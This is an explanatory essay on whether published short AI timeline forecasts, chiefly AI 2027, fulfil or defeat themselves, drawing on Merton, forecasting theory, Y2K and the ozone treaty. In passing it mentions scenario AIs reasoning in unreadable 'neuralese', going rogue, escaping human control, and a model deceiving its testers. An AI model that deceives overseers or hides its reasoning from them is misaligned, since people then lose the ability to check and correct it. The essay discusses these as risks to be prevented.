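# Short AI timeline forecasts as self-defeating warnings

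## How publishing a forecast can make it true or false

A short AI timeline is a forecast that AI will match or surpass human experts across most work within a few years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents one such forecast as a dated story, with 2027 as the single most likely year. Critics say such forecasts are self-fulfilling because investors and governments who hear that powerful AI is close put more money and effort into it, which brings it closer. The opposite argument is that the forecasts are self-defeating because people who hear the warning regulate, prepare or slow down, so what the forecasters warned of comes late or not at all.

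Both sides assume that a published forecast is one of the causes of what happens next. Saffron Huang, a critic of *AI 2027* who works on the societal impacts of AI, made this point in an interview, Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang argued that forecasters are part of the world and cannot simply observe it. Huang's example was venture capital, where hype about a product attracts money that then helps the product win its market. Sociologists have long held that a forecast can help make itself true or false.

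### Merton's two prophecies

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, whose paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) includes a parable about a bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Enough depositors believe the rumour to queue for their money, the queue frightens more depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Belief in the bank's collapse caused the collapse, whereas beliefs about Halley's comet, Merton pointed out, do not change its orbit. In his second example, which is closer to the AI dispute, two nations become convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help bring the war about.

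Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false description of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He thought this especially pernicious because the prophet can later cite events as proof of having been right all along, and he called the result a "reign of error".

A footnote in the same essay describes the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. Merton did not pursue it there and referred readers to his 1936 paper, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". The economics site Econlib illustrates that paper's idea with twentieth-century warnings of mass starvation, which helped to spur the agricultural research that made famine on that scale unlikely.

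People arguing about AI use the words more loosely than Merton did. They call a forecast self-fulfilling if it becomes true, or closer to true, because people acted on it, whether or not it was false to begin with. A self-defeating forecast would have come true but fails because people acted on it.

A different criticism with a similar name concerns the effect of such writing on AI systems. Language models learn from text on the internet, so stories about murderous AI might teach future systems to behave that way. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, responded to that worry separately in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The dispute over timelines is about what people do after reading a forecast.

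### Can a published forecast still be right?

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a published forecast can be correct even if people's reactions to it change the outcome. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election polls and results in a companion paper that year.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) expresses the reasoning with a reaction function, R, which gives the outcome p that follows from each possible published forecast P, so that p = R(P). In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the outcome is the market price of a commodity. Suppliers base their expectations partly on the published price forecast, and the resulting price depends on those expectations. A correct public forecast is a number P* for which R(P*) = P*, meaning that the outcome still equals the forecast after everyone has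 reacted to it.

Such a number exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and bounded, meaning that outcomes stay within a fixed range. The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single quantity a graph is enough. The graph shows the outcome as a curve against the forecast, along with the diagonal where the two are equal. The curve cannot be below the diagonal at the lowest possible forecast or above it at the highest, and because it is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal at some point.

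An AI version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that advanced AI would arrive in 5 years if nobody published anything. Suppose also that a forecast of 10 years or more changes nothing, and that every year by which the forecast falls short of 10 produces 0.4 years of net delay. Then

R(P) = 5 + 0.4 × (10 − P), for forecasts between 0 and 10 years.

If AI would arrive in 5 years with no published forecast, but publishing a 5-year forecast delays it by 2 years, then AI arrives in 7 years and the forecast is wrong. A published forecast of 7 years would also be wrong, because the milder warning causes only 1.2 years of delay and AI arrives in 6.2. A published forecast of about 6.4 years would be correct, because it would cause about 1.4 years of delay.

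This argument depends on continuity, and it is not obvious that political responses are continuous. Suppose instead (again with invented numbers) that legislators ignore any forecast of 6 years or more, and respond to anything shorter with measures that delay AI by 3 years. Every forecast under 6 then leads to arrival in 8 years, and every forecast of 6 or more leads to arrival in 5, so no single number is right. Jordan (1980) later showed, in *On the predictability of economic events*, that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

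Palacio-Vera concludes that forecasters may never learn the correct number, even where one exists. To find it, a forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, since each degree of belief gives a different correct number. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies how to forecast when a decision-maker will use the forecast to set policy. A forecaster who knows the reaction exactly should correct for it in full, and the forecast is then unbiased. If the reaction is uncertain, the best forecast is generally biased, because accepting some systematic error reduces variance. The reaction to AI forecasts is uncertain, because no record exists of how legislatures and investors respond to repeated announcements that machines will soon outperform experts.

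Whether a forecast tends to fulfill or defeat itself depends on who reacts to it. Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers choosing a route are hermits, since each wants the road that the others avoid. Groups of trackers tend to produce self-fulfilling expectations, and groups of hermits tend to produce self-defeating ones. The model is abstract, but it applies fairly naturally to AI. A company that speeds up because it expects its rivals to speed up is a tracker, and a government that steps in because it expects nobody else to is a hermit. The self-defeating argument requires hermits with enough power to affect the outcome.

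### What a self-defeating warning has to assume

The 1954 result is a problem for anyone who hopes that a warning will defeat itself. A forecaster who foresees the reaction and wants to predict what will actually happen can include that reaction in the forecast. Under the first invented rule, that means publishing 6.4 years rather than 5. The warning still does some good by causing a delay of about 1.4 years, but it comes true. A forecast can therefore be both useful and accurate.

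For an honest warning to defeat itself, then, one of two things has to be the case. The forecaster may have underestimated the warning's effect, in which case the forecast was a mistake, if a happy one. Or the number may have been a default forecast, meaning a forecast of what happens if nobody changes course. (A forecaster could also publish a number known to be too short, in order to alarm people, but that is deception and needs a different defence.)

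Huang told Reboot about an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo said the group did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to have that much influence. He added that policy recommendations would make more sense to people who had first seen where things were headed by default. Huang thought Kokotajlo probably underrated the group's influence.

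Reading the number as a default forecast protects the forecaster from being unfairly called wrong. If the claim was "5 years unless people change course", and people did change course, arrival in 7 years does not refute it. But once people have reacted, the forecast is much harder to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had not. A forecaster who wants credit for a default forecast has to say beforehand that it is one, and has to show what would have happened without the reaction.

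### Three cases with invented numbers

Two opposing effects can follow from the same publication, and a simple sum keeps them apart:

Arrival = years without publication + delay from precaution − time saved by extra investment.

All the figures below are invented, and the forecast in each case is 5 years.

| Case | Years without publication | Published forecast | Delay from precaution | Time saved by investment | Arrival |
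|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Two | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Three | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In case one, the forecast would have been right without publication. Precaution outweighs investment, so AI arrives two years later than forecast, and the forecast is self-defeating in the way its defenders hope. In case two, the forecast was badly wrong, because AI was really 10 years away. Publication sets off a rush of investment, and AI arrives in 7 years, so the forecast misses by two years instead of five. It is self-fulfilling in the loose sense that it moved the arrival date closer to the one it predicted, but not in Merton's sense, because the prediction still doesn't come true.

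Cases one and two look identical to anyone who compares only forecasts with arrival dates, because in both the forecast was 5 years and arrival took 7. Yet publication delayed arrival by two years in case one and brought it forward by three in case two. A forecaster in case two could sincerely claim that the warning had delayed arrival, and a sceptic in case one could dismiss the forecaster as an alarmist whose date was two years too early. These mistakes mirror Merton's "reign of error", and only evidence about what people did after reading the forecast can correct them.

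In case three, the forecast would have been accurate if unpublished, but investors respond to it more strongly than regulators do, and AI arrives in 3 years, sooner than forecast. The forecast is now wrong because it was too late, which is not how the forecasters would have wanted it to fail. Critics who think that short timelines are roughly correct and also feed a race should fear this outcome, but they should not call it "self-fulfilling", because the forecast did not come true.

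### The date and the catastrophe

The discussion so far has been about the forecast date. Most people who publish short timelines as warnings care about the date mainly because of what they think might come with it, such as people losing control of AI systems. A warning can prevent that outcome without changing the date.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI will arrive in 5 years and that adequate safeguards would take 8 years at the usual pace. A warning of disaster leads people to finish the safeguards in 4. AI arrives in year 5, as forecast, but the disaster does not happen. The forecast of disaster was self-defeating, even though the forecast of the date was correct. Preparation for the year 2000 computer bug was similar, since no amount of effort could have moved the date.

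The two interact. If the same warning also draws in enough investment to bring AI forward to year 3, the safeguards come a year too late, even though people built them twice as fast. Delay is also often a way to get ready. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project was proposing to hold back superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at every task, and also faster and cheaper) until 2040. The group reasoned that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready. On that view, a delay that people did not use to prepare would make a short-timeline forecast false without making anyone safer.

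### The argument as premises

Put in order, the case for short timelines as self-defeating warnings needs all of the following to hold.

1. **People believe the forecast.** They need not be certain of it, but they must take it seriously enough to act. A forecast that everyone ignores has no effect on the date in either direction.
2. **It reaches people who can slow AI down or prepare for it.** Belief among the general public counts only so far as it moves legislators, regulators or the companies themselves. Investors and hawks, the officials who see AI chiefly as a contest with China that the United States must win, read the same forecast.
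3. **Those people act in time.** Short timelines are at a disadvantage here. The shorter the forecast, the stronger the reason to act, but if it is right there is also less time in which to pass a law or build a safeguard.
4. **Their effect outweighs any acceleration.** For the date, this means that precaution adds more time than investment takes away. For the catastrophe it means that adequate safeguards are ready before the AI is, even if the AI comes early.

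## What Daniel Kokotajlo says AI 2027 was for

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". He got many things wrong in it but correctly predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports and $100 million training runs.

*AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo and four co-authors published on April 3, 2025, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI to speed up its own AI research. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and Chinese government spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. That year, AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes very rapid, which is called an intelligence explosion. By the end of the year, the systems outdo all humans at every task. The story then splits into two endings,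 depending on whether an oversight committee votes to slow down and reassess. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on and everyone eventually dies. In the slowdown ending, humans keep control of the AI, though very few of them hold it, and humanity goes on to settle the solar system.

The group wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending because it also wanted to depict something more hopeful. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they knew many of the details were individually unlikely. For instance, they had to give the AIs some particular goal, and thought the one they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. A story this detailed will be wrong somewhere, so a wrong detail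 is not evidence that anyone heeded the warning.

### Footnote 4

The group wrote on the scenario's front page that *AI 2027* "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal was "predictive accuracy". In footnote 4, attached to that statement, the group said that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that it was "emphatically" not doing this: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". A defender of the group quoted the footnote in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong.

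There is little reason to doubt that Kokotajlo hopes to be wrong. In 2024 he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). But a forecaster can hope to be wrong without expecting the forecast to help prevent what it predicts, as a seismologist does when predicting an earthquake.

SE Gyges, the critic in the LessWrong exchange, thought the footnote was irrelevant. Gyges argued that, whatever the group intended, readers broadly took the story as a recommendation, and as a cautionary tale more about competition with China than about unsafe AI. The footnote can't settle this claim about how people read the piece.

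### The aims Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave

In the introduction to the printed version of *AI 2027*, the group wrote that they had "no desire to hype AI", that society was nowhere near prepared for superintelligence, and that very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through its development. They wanted a broad conversation about where things were heading and how to steer toward something better, and planned to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best competing scenarios. In his note announcing *AI 2027* on LessWrong, Kokotajlo expressed hope that the story would be close enough to reality "to help us all prepare for what's ahead".

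Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, had a more modest aim. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he hoped the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get people arguing about specifics. In the story, researchers let their AIs think in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read. Elsewhere, Alexander hoped that real researchers facing the same choice would remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in *AI 2027*. If they then chose differently, the warning would have helped make that part of the forecast false.

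Kokotajlo stated his priorities most plainly in the comments under a 2025 post on "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by writing out step by step what would happen if governments adopted it. When a reader asked who the AI Futures Project's posts were for, he answered that the group's top priority was being correct. Its second was presenting the ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience, and "targeting specific powerful groups is maybe third priority". The group did talk to people in government, on both sides, but this was not its main work.

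Another reader thought that was inconsistent with the message. The reader argued that somebody who believed there was a year or two left would form a political action committee and tell followers to call Congress. Kokotajlo replied that he had never been that confident about the date. He said his skill was thinking about the future and trying to predict it, not advocacy, which other people were already doing and would probably do better. He also complained that some critics accused him of panicking while this one accused him of not panicking enough.

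The reader had a point, because if a warning is meant to provoke action in time, the people able to act would seem to come first, not third. Kokotajlo answered that the strategy seemed to have worked so far and that he was open to being persuaded otherwise. A reasonable defence, though not quite the one he gave, is that a warning works only if people trust the person giving it, so accuracy has to come before everything else.

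Kokotajlo does not call the forecast self-defeating in any of these statements, so that label is an interpretation. It fits the hope that the events won't happen, the wish to help people prepare and the talk of steering, but he describes himself as a forecaster who would like people to use his forecasts well.

### Huang's objection

In Reboot, Saffron Huang complained that aiming for accurate prediction is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". The group advertised its forecasting record and its research, and Huang thought this would make the events seem basically inevitable to most readers, who haven't thought much about AI. Huang asked why, if the group really wanted to avoid those events, it said so in a footnote inside an information box, and why it didn't point out where people could intervene.

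Huang also thought the story ran so smoothly that a sceptical reader couldn't easily tell which claims rested on which research. Huang saw a sleight of hand in how the group admitted to very wide uncertainty but still focused readers on one particular storyline. Huang also objected that humanity's fate in the scenario depends on whether a committee splits six to four or four to six, which leaves everyone else with nothing to do. A friend of Huang's who works in AI safety had found the piece depressing. Huang wanted readers to notice their own agency, and thought the scenario made the future look like something that happens to them.

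The interviewer compared *AI 2027* with work in climate science, where researchers usually publish a projection together with recommendations for action. The interviewer thought *AI 2027* was like a novel about global warming by a climate scientist who didn't say what to do about it.

Part of Huang's criticism is too harsh. The scenario has two endings because people make different decisions, so it does show at least one place to intervene. The group also wrote that events in 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster than depicted. But Huang was right about how readers would take the date. On November 22, 2025, the group added a note to *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that it did not know exactly when AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) would arrive. A commenter on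 the scenario-scrutiny post told Kokotajlo that 2027 had become his claim to fame, for better or worse.

Kokotajlo expected little influence and wanted readers to see the default path first. He also told Huang, as Huang recounted to Reboot, that a positive vision and policy proposals would come later. He said the group's rule of thumb was that there are "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than getting a few powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang found this mostly sensible but asked why the group hadn't waited to publish the forecast and recommendations together.

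The self-defeating argument is harder to make if the forecast was expected to have little influence. If publication changes very little, the forecast can't do much to cause a race or prevent one. The reaction function is then nearly flat, and whether the published date turns out to be about right doesn't depend on its readers. A defender who says that the forecast was too obscure to excite investors but prominent enough to move legislators has to explain why the two audiences differ.

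One possible explanation is that investors had already heard that AGI might arrive soon, from people with more money behind them, while the warning about losing control was newer, at least to the general public. As *AI 2027* notes in its opening lines, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all publicly predicted AGI within about five years. The scenario could therefore slow AI development more than it speeds it up, even if its total influence is small. Kokotajlo doesn't make this argument in the exchange with Huang, though, and it leaves out the hawks, for whom a story about Chinese spies stealing American AI may also have been news.

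The group was wrong to expect little influence. Millions of people, including Vice President JD Vance, have read the scenario, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. A larger readership makes both effects more likely but doesn't show which is bigger.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the promised recommendations gradually. During 2025 it published posts called "What you can do about AI 2027" and "Early US policy priorities for AGI". On July 9, 2026, it released a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, which it described in the announcement as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays it until 2040.

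Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that under the deal, both countries would forbid intelligence explosions, publish what goes on in the data centres that train frontier AI, and let other companies and countries catch up. They would also arrange for any data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it broke down, so that neither side could use the extra computing power to race faster than before. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other would be able to check. The group argues that checking is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect.

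Plan A is a recommendation, so the group no longer has to disown self-fulfilment. If people carry out the plan because they read it, it has succeeded. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that many options not under consideration now will be later, and that talking about them might help bring that about. This is the closest he comes to a theory of how publishing changes events, and he applied it to the recommendation, not to the forecast.

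The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. These figures suggest that he doesn't expect the 2025 warning to defeat itself, though they aren't the odds of that, since other kinds of slowdown are possible.

The group has also run about 100 war games, most of them starting a few months before AI takes over AI research. The players representing the United States and China quite often agree to shut everything down, but usually only after an AI has gone rogue, when it is too late. People playing a game for an afternoon may not behave as governments would, but the results still count against the idea that a forecast can provoke action in time.

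Plan A starts with a deal with China, but Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. He said he would write it in that order if he were doing it again. His two main reasons are that China is more likely to take the request seriously from a country that has already made some sacrifices, and that domestic rules begin to help at once. The second reason matters because Plan A's deal begins in 2029, while Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. By his own forecast, AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated before the deal begins.

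As a first step, he suggested limiting how much of their computing power companies may use for research. They now use perhaps half of it for research and training, and a cap of 20% might slow progress by a quarter or a half. He added that this would slow China too, because so much Chinese progress comes from copying American work. The AI Futures Project published proposals for domestic regulation on August 5, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. Powerful groups may still be his third priority, but he is giving them more of his time.

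### Why the forecast dates moved

Kokotajlo's dates moved later for a while and then earlier again. This supports the self-defeating argument less well than if they had only moved later as governments took notice. The milestone also changed, so not all the figures below are directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Mid-2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
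| November 2025 | AGI | 2030s |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 |

Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 between the start of the project and publication, according to Astral Codex Ten. 2027 was still the most likely single year, but the median was later because arrival could come much later than 2027 but not much earlier. The figures for April and August 2025 come from the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, and a later version of the article records the move into the 2030s. Lifland's median was later than Kokotajlo's throughout. An "automated coder" is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

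The evidence suggests that the dates slipped in late 2025 for technical reasons, not because of a law, a pause or a company holding back. When the group compared its scenario with events, it found that events had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It also concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up software research when the scenario began.

The reasons for the reversal are clearer. Kokotajlo (2026), writing with Lifland and Brendan Halstead in April, brought the forecast for an automated coder forward by about a year and a half. The main evidence came from METR, which measures AI systems by the length of the coding tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human would need. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, but now thought it was doubling every 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he reduced,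 from three years to one, the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to manage.

The changing dates are explained more simply by progress that looked slower than expected and then faster than by the warning. Anyone who credited the later dates to the warning would have to explain why it had stopped having an effect by April. Dates that move because progress looks slower or faster are no evidence that anyone heeded the forecast.

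In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. Extrapolations from METR's task lengths, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from company revenue had given similar answers, and the group now estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, China merged its AI companies' research into a single national effort in mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. That result fits a forecast that defeated itself as well as one that was simply wrong, and nobody has identified a Chinese official who held back after reading the scenario.

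In the same update, the group admitted that it had been unclear whether its dates forecast what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, and that some of its members had been assuming the opposite of what its documents implied. The dates are now default forecasts, which assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. They can move earlier if short timelines attract investors, but won't move later if short timelines persuade a government to restrain AI companies by law. Investment affects them because it buys more computing power, which the group's model takes into account.

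## Y2K and other warnings that people acted on

Nobody can yet check whether short AI timeline forecasts are self-defeating, but people have acted on many older warnings. The usual example is the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to prevent computer failures, and very little broke when the date changed.

### The two-digit year

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s stored years as two digits because storage was expensive. A punched card held only 80 characters, and leaving out the "19" saved two of them. Sums with such dates worked as long as both dates fell in the same century. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer engineer, used his own age as an example in *You've got to be Kidding!* (1997). He was born in 1955, so in 1996 a program would calculate his age as

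96 − 55 = 41,

but on January 1, 2000 the same program would get

00 − 55 = −55.

Programs used the same subtraction for interest, overdue bills and expiry dates. When the answer was nonsense, a program might keep running, save the error in a database or stop. The historian Zachary Loeb points out in *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026) that it was almost impossible to know in advance which would happen.

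Correcting a date was easy, but finding them all was hard because programmers had given dates whatever names they liked (de Jager mentions "Snowball"). A large company might have 100 million lines of code. At one second per line, one person working normal hours would need 13 years to look at them all.

### Three decades of warnings

Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, began lobbying for four-digit years with 47 colleagues in 1960, according to a timeline in Time. His first published warning was a single sentence in *What's the Date?* (1971), a note about a new standard for writing dates that allowed two-digit years. Bemer advised "extreme caution" in using them for machine processing. He didn't mention the year 2000 until a magazine article in 1979, which also had little effect.

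De Jager's "Doomsday 2000", published in the trade paper Computerworld in September 1993, was more dramatic, comparing the industry to a driver who sees a crash coming and can't avoid it. Even so, only 15% of senior managers in a 1995 British survey knew about the problem, a former leader of Deloitte's Y2K work recalled in Gulf Times. Congress held its first hearing on April 16, 1996. Estimates given there were $30 billion to repair the federal government's computers and up to $600 billion worldwide, according to a chronology by Richard Nunno, *Year 2000 Problem* (1999).

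De Jager said he wanted his forecast to fail. He made clear in advance that it was a default forecast, a prediction of what would happen if nobody acted. His 1997 article begins with the condition "Unless they are fixed", and he told readers that thinking about the consequences would make the disaster less likely.

After 1996, auditors told companies that they wouldn't sign off on accounts without credible assurance that the business would survive past January 2000. President Clinton set up a council in February 1998 to coordinate the Y2K work, and Congress limited the legal liability of companies that shared what they knew about the problem in good faith. In March 1998 the government's auditors still expected some critical federal systems to miss the deadline.

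The federal government eventually spent $8.34 billion on Y2K, less than a third of the 1996 estimate. The $8.34 billion figure comes from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The report also cites a Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for the whole United States. Estimates of worldwide spending range from about $300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to $500 billion, from a Newsweek journalist.

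### What failed on January 1

The Senate committee listed hundreds of faults, though it could not verify each one or be sure that Y2K had caused it. A Pentagon intelligence satellite system failed at its ground station. A fault at a bank delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, seven American nuclear plants had minor problems in systems unrelated to safety, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Organisations fixed most of the faults quickly, and none caused serious disruption.

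By then, officials no longer expected a disaster. Late in 1999, Clinton said he foresaw "no major national breakdowns", as CBS News reported in *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. One reason for optimism, unrelated to repairs, was that some of the most frightening predictions had turned out to be false alarms. These concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of them to fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower.

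### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

In the USINFO interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), John Koskinen, who led Clinton's Y2K council, said the date change passed quietly because the repairs had worked, not because the problem had never been serious.

The Australian economist John Quiggin disagreed in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He reasoned that if repairs had prevented a disaster, places that made few repairs should have had one. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to stay away. Yet Italy was fine, and so were small businesses and schools that had done little. Quiggin concluded that most of the money was wasted and that, outside a few critical systems, organisations should have fixed faults only once they appeared. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist,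 also pointed to the countries that had spent little, and called the bug "an amusing millennial panic".

Defenders of the repairs have several replies. Late starters could use diagnostic software and experience that American spending had already produced, and many set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. Large companies in Italy and Spain had not ignored Y2K even if their governments were quiet about it, according to The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000). A small firm with a broken invoicing program could write invoices by hand. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, also said many people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about their failures, as the Deseret News reported in *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

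Some of those who had not prepared did have problems. Rankin noted in *Rankin On Thursday*, a New Zealand column, that the Gambia had major ones. The Senate committee's list for Italy includes failed court computers in Naples and Venice, and a court system in Bari that erased its 1999 data. The committee also recorded malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France. These were real faults, but Quiggin thought people could fix faults of this kind afterwards.

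In reply to the point about borrowed tools, Quiggin argued that if safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, as the official account held, nobody could have borrowed it from the Americans. He also asked why, if borrowing worked, Australia didn't do the same and save some of its A$12 billion. The first argument is strong, but the second is weaker because somebody had to develop the tools before anyone could borrow them.

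The defenders' better evidence is the faults that testers found before 2000, because it doesn't depend on guessing what would have happened without repairs. In 1993, staff at NORAD, the North American air defence command, set their computer clocks forward to January 1, 2000, and the system that warns of nuclear missiles crashed. The former Deloitte consultant described faults in many PCs and in computers that controlled factories.

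Some defences of the spending were much worse. Stephen Horn, who led the House's oversight, argued that company boards would never have let hundreds of millions of dollars be wasted. His panel had not investigated whether any money was wasted, according to Computerworld's *Congress fed Y2K spending justified*. Quiggin explains why boards might well have allowed it. Managers faced blame and lawsuits if they skipped the repairs and suffered a failure, but nobody would sue them for repairing too much.

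The evidence favours those who defend the Y2K repairs to critical systems, and Quiggin himself accepted that these systems needed vigorous repair. He is probably right that most other systems did not. Y2K was therefore partly a self-defeating forecast and partly a false alarm, but no government did the cost-benefit study needed to tell how much it was of each.

### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is the tendency to think a danger was never real because preparation kept the damage small. People who laugh at the Y2K warnings may be making this mistake. But the idea is easy to abuse, since anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it.

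If people prepare for a predicted disaster and nothing happens, that is only weak evidence that the warning was false, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a warning is equally likely to be real or a false alarm, and that preparation has a 90% chance of preventing a real disaster. If nothing happens, the probability that the warning was real falls only from 50% to about 47%. Now suppose that people who didn't prepare are also unharmed, and that the chance of this would have been only 20% if the danger were real. The probability then drops to about 15%. If testers instead find a serious fault, and the chance of finding one is 90% when the danger is real and 10% when it is a false alarm, the probability rises from 47% to about 89%.

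The claim that a heeded warning prevented a disaster therefore needs support from either a comparison with people who didn't prepare or a record of faults that people found and fixed. Koskinen had better evidence, but his inference from the quiet day alone was weak.

For AI, it will be hard to fairly compare countries that prepared with those that didn't, because if one country ignored the warnings and lost control of an AI system, the others could suffer too. Records of faults fixed before release are more promising. For example, a developer might find that a model deceives its testers and correct this. To credit a warning with delaying AI, one would want equally concrete evidence, such as a training run that a company cancelled or a law that made a company wait.

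### A clearer success

The destruction of the ozone layer is a better example than Y2K of a disaster that people prevented. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required countries to phase them out.

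In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues modelled a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. In the model, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone was actually expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most places and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The estimate of what would have happened without a treaty comes only from a model, but the chemistry behind it is well tested, and measurements show that chlorine in the upper atmosphere fell after countries cut production.

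### Two warnings that fed a race

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. They warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. They asked the government for help speeding up American research, not for restraint.

Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first provided $6,000. A British report in 1941 probably did more than the letter to start a full-scale programme. The United States spent about $2 billion on it and tested a bomb in July 1945. In 1942 the German army had given up on building one in time for the war. Szilard spent the summer of 1945 petitioning against the bomb's use, and Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Germany never built the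 bomb they feared, though the letter was not the reason. The more general forecast, that such bombs were possible, came true sooner because people acted on it.

The "missile gap" was a false alarm that had similar effects. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 500 long-range missiles in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, using spy satellite pictures, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Although the United States was ahead, the Kennedy administration still expanded its missile force, and the Soviet Union built up its own through the 1960s. This resembles Merton's example of two nations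 arming against each other.

### Is AI like Y2K?

Articles in Bloomberg and the Guardian have asked whether fear of AI is the next Y2K. Sceptics like the comparison because they remember Y2K as a fuss about nothing. Some people who worry about AI answer that Y2K passed quietly because programmers fixed the dates. They add that programmers knew how to do this, whereas nobody has an agreed method for making superintelligence behave as intended. This is a good reply to the sceptics, but the difference also makes Y2K a less encouraging precedent for AI.

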